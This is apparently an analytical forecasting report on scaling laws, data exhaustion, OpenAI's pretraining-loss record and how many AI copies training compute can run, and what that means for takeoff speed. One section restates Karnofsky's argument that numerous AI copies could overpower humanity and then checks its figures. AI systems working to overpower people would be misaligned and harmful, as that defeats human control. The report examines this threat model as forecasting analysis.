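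Barnett and Besiroglu treated the result as an upper bound, because an AI system might transform science without writing like a scientist, or transform the economy in some other way first. They put probability distributions on φ and on the required length of text, and ruled out compute levels that existing training runs had already reached. They then added projections of algorithmic progress, spending and hardware prices. They forecast a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50 percent by 2033 and 79 percent by 2100. Their median is almost 20 years earlier than that of Cotra's 2020 report.

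The date is very sensitive to φ and the required length, neither of which anybody has measured. A tenfold change in either one changes the compute requirement about 400,000-fold. Even if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate in the section on brain-based forecasts, that shifts the date by five and a half years.

The estimate of E is also uncertain. The original fit gives 1.69 and the corrected fit gives 1.82, a difference more than 50 times the 0.0022 that the example depends on. The method therefore extrapolates a distance from E that is far smaller than the uncertainty in E. The upper bound also holds only if imitation implies competence. A model could invent experimental results that no judge could tell from real ones by reading the paper, and still be unable to run the experiment.

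### A forecast of GPT-4

A forecast posted shortly before GPT-4's release in March 2023 is easier to check. The forecaster assumed OpenAI would use 2,000 to 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for one to six months, and derived a compute budget from this. Chinchilla's results then gave a model size and a number of tokens, and the loss formula gave a loss of 1.87, compared with 2.00 for GPT-3. The forecaster drew a straight line through the MMLU scores of five earlier models, plotted against their predicted losses, and used it to predict GPT-4's score.

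| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, estimated |
| Parameters | About 200 billion | 280 billion active, 1.8 trillion total, leaked |
| Training tokens | 4 trillion | About 12 trillion, implied by the figures above |
| MMLU score | 78.9 percent | 86.4 percent |

The compute estimate in the table, from Epoch AI, is 3.6 times the forecaster's median and about twice their 75th percentile. The forecast of model size was close if active parameters are the right comparison. For total parameters, it was too low by a factor of nine because the forecaster expected a dense model.

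Most of the error in the predicted MMLU score seems to come from the compute estimate. With 280 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, the same formula gives a loss of 1.83, and the same line then gives about 87 percent, almost exactly GPT-4's score. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the line is based on five models and would pass 100 percent at a loss of about 1.77, and the formula doesn't account for GPT-4's sparsity or what data it was trained on.

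The forecaster also concluded, more tentatively, that GPT-4 was unlikely to be as big an improvement as GPT-3 had been, because the loss would fall by only 0.13, compared with 0.58 between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The forecaster acknowledged that new abilities might appear anyway. A given drop in loss is harder to achieve near the lower limit and can matter more there.

### Which way the assumption errs

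An overtrained model has a higher loss than a compute-optimal one trained with the same compute, so a forecast that assumes compute-optimal training underestimates the loss of the overtrained models that developers release.

This error is fairly small. By the corrected formula, a model trained on 400 tokens per parameter instead of 20 has the same loss as an optimal model trained with slightly less than half the compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that frontier models are trained at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, where matching an optimal model's loss takes about five times the compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, overtraining would delay reaching a given loss by about half a year in the first case and a year in the second. The delay may be somewhat longer, since formulas like this one tend to overestimate the value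 of extra data at extreme ratios.

If 30x sparsity is worth six times the compute, it more than makes up for the penalty of training on 400 tokens per parameter. Better data adds to this. Patel and Han took a publicly known training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data was worth 12 times the compute and the newer recipes 3.7 times, or about 44 times together.

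Those runs used a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and the split between data and recipes may be different for large models. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text. Recipes could matter more, because small experiments would miss most of the benefit of methods that work better at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that the benefit of some methods, including mixture-of-experts, can grow with training compute.

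On balance, a forecaster who applied the 2022 formula unchanged would have underestimated what a given amount of compute could achieve. The Direct Approach avoids some of this error because it includes algorithmic progress, starting from the rate in image recognition of 2.5-fold a year.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Until late 2026, outsiders had little chance to compare the formula with the leading closed models. Then OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explains that he wanted AI companies to use such figures as a basis for shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began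 to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

The Chinchilla formula implies a slowdown instead. If compute grows fivefold a year, L − E falls by a quarter each year, so each year's drop is three quarters as large as the last. A forecaster who extended the 2022–2025 line would have expected the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 to take more than six years, but at the new rate it takes less than one.

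But the slow years are at least as hard to reconcile with the formula as the fast one. The effective compute implied by the record depends on E, which OpenAI hasn't published for its code. The estimates here assume that loss improves with compute at the same exponent as in the corrected formula, starting from 0.90 in early 2026. If E is 0.3, the slow trend corresponds to effective compute growing by 1.2 times a year and the fast one to about 5 times. If E is 0.6, the slow trend corresponds to 1.5 times a year and the fast one to about 60 times. Either way, OpenAI's base models improved much less before 2026 than fivefold growth in compute would have allowed.

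gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, offers a simple explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute that had been available for some time. If so, the seven-fold acceleration is partly a recovery and shouldn't be extended far into the future. This seems the most natural reading, though it doesn't exclude a real speedup in research. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

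Measurement problems could also distort the curve. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for it. The new tokenizer puts more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it wouldn't explain the drop in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. Anthropic's losses also fell in 2026, so the curve is less likely to be purely an artifact.

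None of this directly tests the formula, because OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. The record does undermine any forecast that uses fixed constants to convert calendar time into loss. The constants describe one recipe and one dataset from 2022, and a company's rate of improvement on them can stay near zero for three years and then jump.

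Loss also leaves out much of what makes models more capable. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, at a fixed pretraining loss, open reasoning models still improve about half as fast as the best open models overall (interval 35 to 75 percent). Most of this improvement probably comes from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. The Direct Approach's milestone is a level of loss, so a model could do transformative work well before it reaches that level. This is consistent with the Direct Approach's claim to give an upper bound, but it makes the bound less informative.

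### When the text runs out

In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI projected when developers would run out of public text. They estimated how much text exists, then projected how much the largest training run would use, both by extending the historical growth of datasets and by calculating the compute-optimal dataset for each future year's compute. They expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. Their 2024 revision moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, largely because filtered web text had turned out to be more useful than they had assumed. They projected a slightly earlier date if developers overtrain.

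The effect of overtraining follows from the 6ND rule. A run on D tokens at r tokens per parameter has D/r parameters, so it takes

C = 6D²/r.

With 400 trillion tokens and a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the model has 20 trillion parameters and the run takes 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At a ratio of 200, the model has 2 trillion parameters and the run takes 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the text runs out at a tenth of the compute. The table also gives the year in which training compute would reach each level if it grew fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI used in 2024, starting from Llama 3.1 405B in mid-2024.

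| Tokens per parameter | Compute that uses 400 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8 × 10²⁸ | 2029 |
| 40 | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 2029 |
| 200 | 4.8 × 10²⁷ | 2028 |
| 400 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 2027 |
| 2,000 | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | 2026 |

Overtraining by a factor of ten therefore makes the text run out less than two years sooner. Running out is also less serious for an overtrained model than for one already at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who has used all the text at 200 tokens per parameter can still make the model ten times larger before reaching that ratio, and loss will keep falling along the way.

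Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be usable in 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. It started from the indexed web, which held about 500 trillion tokens, more than 30 times the largest training sets then known. It then added roughly 400 trillion tokens for images and video, counting each image or second of video as 22 tokens.

The top of the range, 24 quadrillion tokens, depends on generous assumptions. It starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video, and assumes that the total doubles by 2030, that 80 percent is discarded as low quality, and that models train on the rest ten times.

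The compute figures assume roughly Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same stock of data supports only about 5 × 10²⁷ to 10³¹ FLOP. One of Epoch AI's main conclusions was that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030 and that electricity would probably be the first limit. Such a run needs about 800 trillion tokens at a ratio of 20 but 2.6 quadrillion at 200, so data could easily be the first limit for a heavily overtrained model.

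### Repetition, synthetic data and sparse models

Because C grows with the square of D, four passes through a dataset would support 16 times the compute if they were as good as four times as much text. But repeated text is worth less than new text, and its value falls with each pass. Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of passes through a small, carefully filtered dataset work worse than training on a larger one of lower average quality. The ten passes at the top of Epoch AI's range therefore look optimistic.

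Synthetic data could remove the limit but would require more compute. Epoch AI considered a developer who uses one model to write the training data for a second model with ten times the training compute. If the first model spends ten times as much inference compute on reasoning, its output might be good enough to train the second. Writing the data would then take about as much compute as training on it, so the total would double. If compute grows fivefold a year, that would mean a delay of about five months.

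Training on synthetic data works best where a program can check the output, as with code and mathematics. Elsewhere, errors may build up as models learn from other models' text. Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its estimate because the evidence was mixed. Patel and Han didn't test whether it can replace new human text, but they consider the question crucial to further progress in pretraining.

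Sparse models run out of training text at a lower level of compute than dense models. If the best ratio is 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model and 120 tokens per active parameter at 8x sparsity, 400 trillion tokens are enough for 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP of dense training but only 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP of sparse training. If 8x sparsity also makes training three times as compute-efficient, the sparse model reaches the same loss at its data limit as the dense model does at its own, with a third of the compute. The losses match only to the extent that the gain in compute efficiency equals the increase in tokens per active parameter.

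In late 2026 it is hard to tell how close the leading companies are to the limit, because they keep their token counts secret and disclose little about their compute. The largest training set disclosed for the models in this report's tables is Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 45 trillion tokens at 120 tokens per active parameter. At Patel and Han's extreme of 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, it would use about 180 trillion, close to the 200 trillion unique tokens that Nesov assumes a developer can collect. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, Nesov's original estimate for 2026, would use about 160 trillion even at 120 tokens per active parameter.

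The 2022 projection that good text would run out before 2026 was probably too early, since pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than in the years before. At 120 tokens per active parameter, 200 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, a company whose runs now use 10²⁶ FLOP would reach that size in just under two years, and one already at Nesov's figure in about three months.

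## How many AI copies a training run's compute can support

Models of AI takeoff estimate how fast AI will improve as it approaches and passes human level. One of their inputs is the number of copies of a new system that could run at once. Training takes a huge number of chips, which the developer can then use to run the finished model, so takeoff modelers often start by asking how many copies those chips could support.

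### The count depends on training tokens

A training run on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP. If it lasts T seconds, the chips perform 6ND/T FLOP per second. By the 2N rule, producing a token takes 2N FLOP, so the same chips can produce

(6ND/T) ÷ 2N = 3D/T

tokens per second. The parameter count N cancels out. A smaller model is still cheaper to run, but it also gets through more training tokens in the same time on the same chips, so D already reflects its size.

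Converting tokens into a number of copies requires choosing a speed for each copy. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts human thinking speed at around 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second, so 10 tokens a second is a reasonable round number. With a compute budget C and r tokens per parameter, the number of training tokens D is √(rC/6), and the number of copies grows with the square root of both C and r. The table assumes a run of 10⁷ seconds, or about four months.

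| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Copies at 10 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 20 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 550,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 200 | 290 billion | 58 trillion | 1.7 million |
| 10²⁷ | 20 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 1.7 million |
| 10²⁷ | 200 | 910 billion | 183 trillion | 5.5 million |

The two middle rows have the same count because both models trained on 58 trillion tokens, even though one is ten times the size of the other.

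At 10²⁷ FLOP, training on 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20 gives 3.2 times as many copies, but of a slightly worse model. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal model could match the overtrained model's loss with about 57 percent of the compute. It would have 2.2 trillion parameters, and the full set of chips could run 2.3 million copies of it, so overtraining gives about 2.4 times as many copies at equal loss.

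### Karnofsky's estimate and the supply of data

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* makes the best-known argument based on the number of AI copies. Using Cotra's estimates, Karnofsky calculated that the compute used to train the first human-level AI, in around 2036, could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky concluded that AI systems could overpower humanity through their numbers, even if they were no smarter than people.

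A reader of the essay checked this without using the brain as a reference point. If a developer uses as much compute to run a model as to train it, the model can produce roughly as much text as it was trained on. (By the 6ND and 2N rules, it can produce three times as much.) The gap between the compute needed for training and for running therefore depends on the amount of training data, and the reader expected data to run short long before compute did. In the reader's view, language datasets could grow at most 100 to 1,000 times, while hardware progress and higher spending could increase compute far more. Developers would then train larger and larger models on about the same amount of text. The number of copies would jump in the next few years and then level off, while each copy kept getting better. In Cotra's framework, by contrast, the gap keeps growing as models become more capable.

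The reader's argument is consistent with the formula, and Karnofsky's number looks very high for a language model. To run 300 million copies for a year at 10 tokens per second, a developer would have to train the model on about 30 quadrillion tokens, nearly 900 times as many as Qwen3 was trained on. If training data is limited to Nesov's 200 trillion unique tokens, a four-month run supports about 6 million copies.

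The reader named two ways around this limit, repeating data many times and generating new data, and gave them only a 30 percent chance of making a big difference. Reinforcement learning has made generated data more important. It takes a model about 2N FLOP to generate a token and 6N to train on it, with no new human text needed. If a developer doubles a run's compute this way, using twice as many chips for the same time, those chips can run twice as many copies, so a shortage of text doesn't strictly cap the number of copies.

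### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 takeoff report for Open Philanthropy gives separate best guesses for the compute needed to train an AI that can do all cognitive work (10³⁶ FLOP, using 2020 algorithms) and to run it (10¹⁶ FLOP per second). A training run of 10⁷ seconds would then need chips that perform 10²⁹ FLOP per second. Those chips could run 10¹³ copies, which matches Davidson's figure of about 10 trillion.

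Most of those copies come from the assumption that training takes an extremely large amount of compute. A model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to produce 10 tokens per second has 500 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training it would take only 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, and the chips used for training could run 300 million copies. The remaining factor of 33,000 comes from Cotra's long horizons.

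Davidson has also done the calculation with Chinchilla's ratio, assuming 1.5 FLOP per parameter for each token and multiplying training compute by 1.5 to allow for a slightly longer horizon. A run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP then produces a model with 471 billion parameters, and the run's chips can generate 4.24 million tokens per second, enough for 424,000 parallel tasks at 10 tokens per second each. The simpler 3D/T rule gives 300,000 tasks. A hundred times the compute gives ten times as many tasks. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* uses that larger example, with about 40 million tokens per second.

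The speed assumed for each copy can greatly change the estimated number of copies. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects enough compute by about 2035 to run hundreds of millions of the best AI systems. The supporting calculation uses a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP and gets 346 million copies at one token per second each. At 10 tokens per second, there would be about 35 million.

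In Davidson's model, developers can also substitute runtime compute for training compute by having a weaker AI think for longer or make many attempts. In one result the report cites, generating 100 solutions to a math problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. In Davidson's example, a developer who trains with 10³⁴ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, and has enough compute to run 100 billion copies of the full-strength AI, might get the output of 1 billion such copies from the weaker one. Davidson estimates that this substitution could reduce the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude and bring it forward by about five years.

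The trade only works if the developer has copies to spare. Runtime compute is rarely a bottleneck in Davidson's simulations, but the report warns that if AGI takes less than 10²⁸ FLOP to train, its developer may not be able to run enough copies to speed up research much. That warning seemed minor when the best guess for the training requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP. It matters more if training runs not much larger than those of 2026 could produce human-level AI. Even Crox's revised requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP would cut the number of copies from 10 trillion to 2 billion if each copy took the same compute to run.

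### AI 2027's million fast copies

AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, assumes much faster progress than Davidson did and much larger models than developers have since disclosed. Its numbers come from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). In the scenario, the leading company has a model early in 2027 that takes as much compute to run as a dense model with 10 trillion parameters. Dean got this size by scaling up from GPT-4 to a training run about 1,000 times larger. AI systems then do most of the company's research and find ways to distill the same abilities into smaller models, so by the end of the year the best model takes only as much compute to run as one with 2 trillion parameters.

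| 2027 | Model size (dense-equivalent) | Copies | Tokens per second per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 |
| Second quarter | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 |
| Third quarter | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 |
| Fourth quarter | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 |

The forecast's summary projects about a million copies at the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 2.6 times as many tokens in total as in the table. Both versions use only 6 percent of the company's compute.

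Dean calculates the tradeoff between the number of copies and their speed from how fast chips can read their memory. One hypothetical 2027 chip, about as powerful as 100 H100s, holds a whole 10-trillion-parameter model and the caches of 440 conversations. A thousand of these chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. Spreading each model over ten chips and serving only ten conversations per model gives 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. This makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output by a factor of 15. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models the same tradeoff in more detail, including the limits on arithmetic and on communication between chips.

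Dean's calculation leaves out the limit on how fast the chips can do arithmetic, which matters for the larger model. By the 2N rule, the table's first-quarter output would take 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. The chips set aside for it have a peak of 4 × 10²⁰ at 16-bit precision, or perhaps four times that at 4-bit, so they would have to run at about 86 percent of their 4-bit peak. The fourth-quarter output would need only about a quarter of that peak, which is much more plausible. The million copies in the summary would need two thirds of it.

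However, Dean probably overestimated the memory each copy needs. Dean's calculation allows about 25 gigabytes for a conversation of 20,000 tokens. Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, needs about 0.7 gigabytes for a conversation of the same length.

By late 2026, the scenario was close on spending but had training runs that were far too large. It has the leading company spending $30 billion to $40 billion on compute in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter. The scenario's main training run ending in February 2026 uses 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its next run, ending in March 2027, uses 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 13 times what Nesov now expects for Anthropic's next big pretraining run.

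The models are probably smaller too. Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters are about a hundredth of the scenario's early-2027 figure, and even Nesov's estimate of 450 billion for the Opus 4 models is less than a twentieth of it. A company with AI 2027's chips and a model of either size could run many more copies than the scenario has. But those copies might not be able to do the scenario's research, since Dean assumed that the first models able to do it would be far larger.

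Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly expects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, and that the model could work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It isn't clear whether he means both to be true at once. Two million copies running at 100 tokens per second each would generate 200 million tokens per second in total. By the 3D/T rule, the chips from a four-month training run could supply that only if the model had trained on about 670 trillion tokens.

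### What the world's chips can serve

The 3D/T rule assumes that chips do as much useful arithmetic when they run a model as when they train it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides a check by estimating the world's capacity to produce tokens. It assumes that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, serve Kimi K2.6, which has 32 billion active parameters. Epoch AI calculated how long the chips would spend on arithmetic and on reading memory, then adjusted the results to match 111 real tests.

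The number of copies depends heavily on how much text the model has to read before it writes. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates with the 2N rule, assuming that chips reach 40 percent of their peak 4-bit speed and that each input token takes as much compute as an output token.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second by the 2N rule | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
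| 8,000 | 29 billion | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 10 billion | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 2 billion | 500 million |

The simple rule is fairly accurate for short inputs but four times too high for the longest ones, where attention takes more arithmetic and the caches take longer to read. If it ignored input, as the copy calculations above do, it would give 260 billion output tokens per second, between 13 and 500 times Epoch AI's estimates. That comparison overstates the gap for a copy that reads a document once and then works on it for hours, because Epoch AI assumes that each request starts from scratch, while an agent that keeps its cache doesn't have to process the same text again.

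Inactive experts also take time to read from memory, and serving many users together spreads that time across them. In Epoch AI's basic calculation for short inputs, a GB200 rack with about 870 users is limited by arithmetic, so the unused experts don't slow it down. With 100 users, it produces only a sixth as many tokens. Inactive experts are therefore a much bigger problem for a developer who wants a few fast copies than for one who wants a million slow ones.

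Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world's chips could run between 50 million and 2 billion copies of Kimi K2.6 at 10 tokens per second each. The report cites an estimate that AI providers already process about 5 billion tokens per second, including input. The chips could process all of those tokens with Kimi K2.6 and still have spare capacity, at least for short and medium-length inputs. But Epoch AI thinks demand is growing about tenfold a year, while capacity for a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold, so the spare capacity may not last.

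### How many tokens equal a worker

A copy that produces tokens at the speed of human thought won't necessarily work at human speed. METR measures how long software tasks take people, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. To keep pace with that person, GPT-5 would have to produce 28 to 280 tokens per second, which is 3 to 28 times the 10 tokens per second used in the calculations above.

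Epoch AI estimated how many workers OpenAI's computers could replace in late 2025, on tasks that AI could already do. It put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. The estimate based on thinking speed is 80 million workers, and the one based on the METR tasks is 2.4 million to 24 million. The combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

Dividing OpenAI's inference compute by 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Cotra's estimate for the brain, gives far fewer workers, only about 100,000. Brain-based forecasts may therefore have overestimated the compute needed to run each copy, which lowers the count, and greatly overestimated the compute needed for training, which raises it. These two errors would partly cancel.

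The next table puts the main effects side by side. Each row changes one thing and keeps the chips the same.

| Change | Effect on the number of copies |
|---|---|
| 200 training tokens per parameter instead of 20 | 3.2 times as many, or 2.4 times at equal loss |
| 30x sparsity instead of a dense model | 2.4 times as many, or 6 times at equal loss |
| Distillation into a model a fifth of the size | 5 times as many |
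| A new model with twice the active parameters | Half as many |
| 28 to 280 tokens per second to match one worker | A third to a twenty-eighth as many |
| 128,000 input tokens per 1,000 output tokens instead of 8,000 | A fortieth as many |

The figures for sparsity are based on the assumptions that 30x sparsity is equivalent to six times as much training compute and that it raises the best ratio of tokens to active parameters sixfold. The second assumption is weaker. If a developer uses the gain to train a better model with the same compute, the number of copies rises by a factor of the square root of six, or about 2.4. If the developer only wants to match the original loss, each copy needs a sixth of the compute to run.

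These effects overlap, so multiplying them all together would be misleading. For example, distillation and overtraining are both ways to produce small models. Long reasoning alone could cancel all the gains from overtraining and sparsity, and so could long inputs for agents that can't reuse their caches.

The chips used for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 120 tokens per active parameter could run about 1.3 million copies of the model at 10 tokens per second each. At the token rates GPT-5 needed on METR's tasks, the same chips could match roughly 50,000 to 500,000 people at any moment. The copies could do up to three times as much work per day as that many people, since they can run for 24 hours instead of eight. These figures are probably the right order of magnitude for a single training run in 2026, but a developer with several times as many chips as its largest run needs could run several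 times as many copies.

The number of copies at a given level of ability rises quickly after that. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, partly because of cheaper hardware and partly because of better models. If the same decline applied to human-level work, a developer could run about 13 times as many copies a year later without spending more. But new models may be larger or reason for longer, so the newest and most capable system may never be that cheap.

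### What the count says about takeoff speed

Even the lower counts would greatly increase AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have a combined staff of around 10,000, many of whom aren't researchers. Davidson allows for the possibility that an early system is much less efficient and needs 1,000 tokens to match one second of human work. The 40 million tokens per second in the talk would then still equal 40,000 people working without a break.

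Automating the whole economy is harder. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers equal about a hundredth or less of the world's working population. The training runs in Davidson's model were so large that their chips could run trillions of copies, so Davidson could mostly ignore limits on runtime compute. If human-level AI arrives early, from a much smaller run, its developer will have fewer copies at first, and runtime compute could delay full automation. If cost fell 13-fold per year, a hundredfold shortage would last a little under two years.

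The speed of research depends on compute for experiments as well as the number of AI copies, and the two compete for the same chips. In AI 2027, the leading company ends 2027 with 35 percent of its compute on experiments and only 6 percent on running AI researchers, since more researchers would leave too little for testing their ideas. Davidson considers the need for experiment compute the strongest objection to a fast takeoff, though not a decisive one. With abundant AI labor, a company could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and concentrate on improvements such as better prompting, which need few large experiments.

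Retraining also takes time, but faster progress partly offsets this. Davidson points out that if AI researchers had made training 10,000 times more efficient, a company could train for one month instead of three and still get more than 3,000 times the effective compute.

Diminishing returns could matter more than the starting number of copies. In Davidson's example, one AI writes three research papers in three months, and the results let the same chips run two copies. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and progress accelerates. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows. Starting with a million copies would shorten every doubling, but progress would still speed up only if each doubling took less than twice as much work as the last. In the image-recognition data Davidson cites, each doubling took slightly less than twice as much work.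 That margin is too small, and image recognition too different from language-model research, to support a confident forecast either way.
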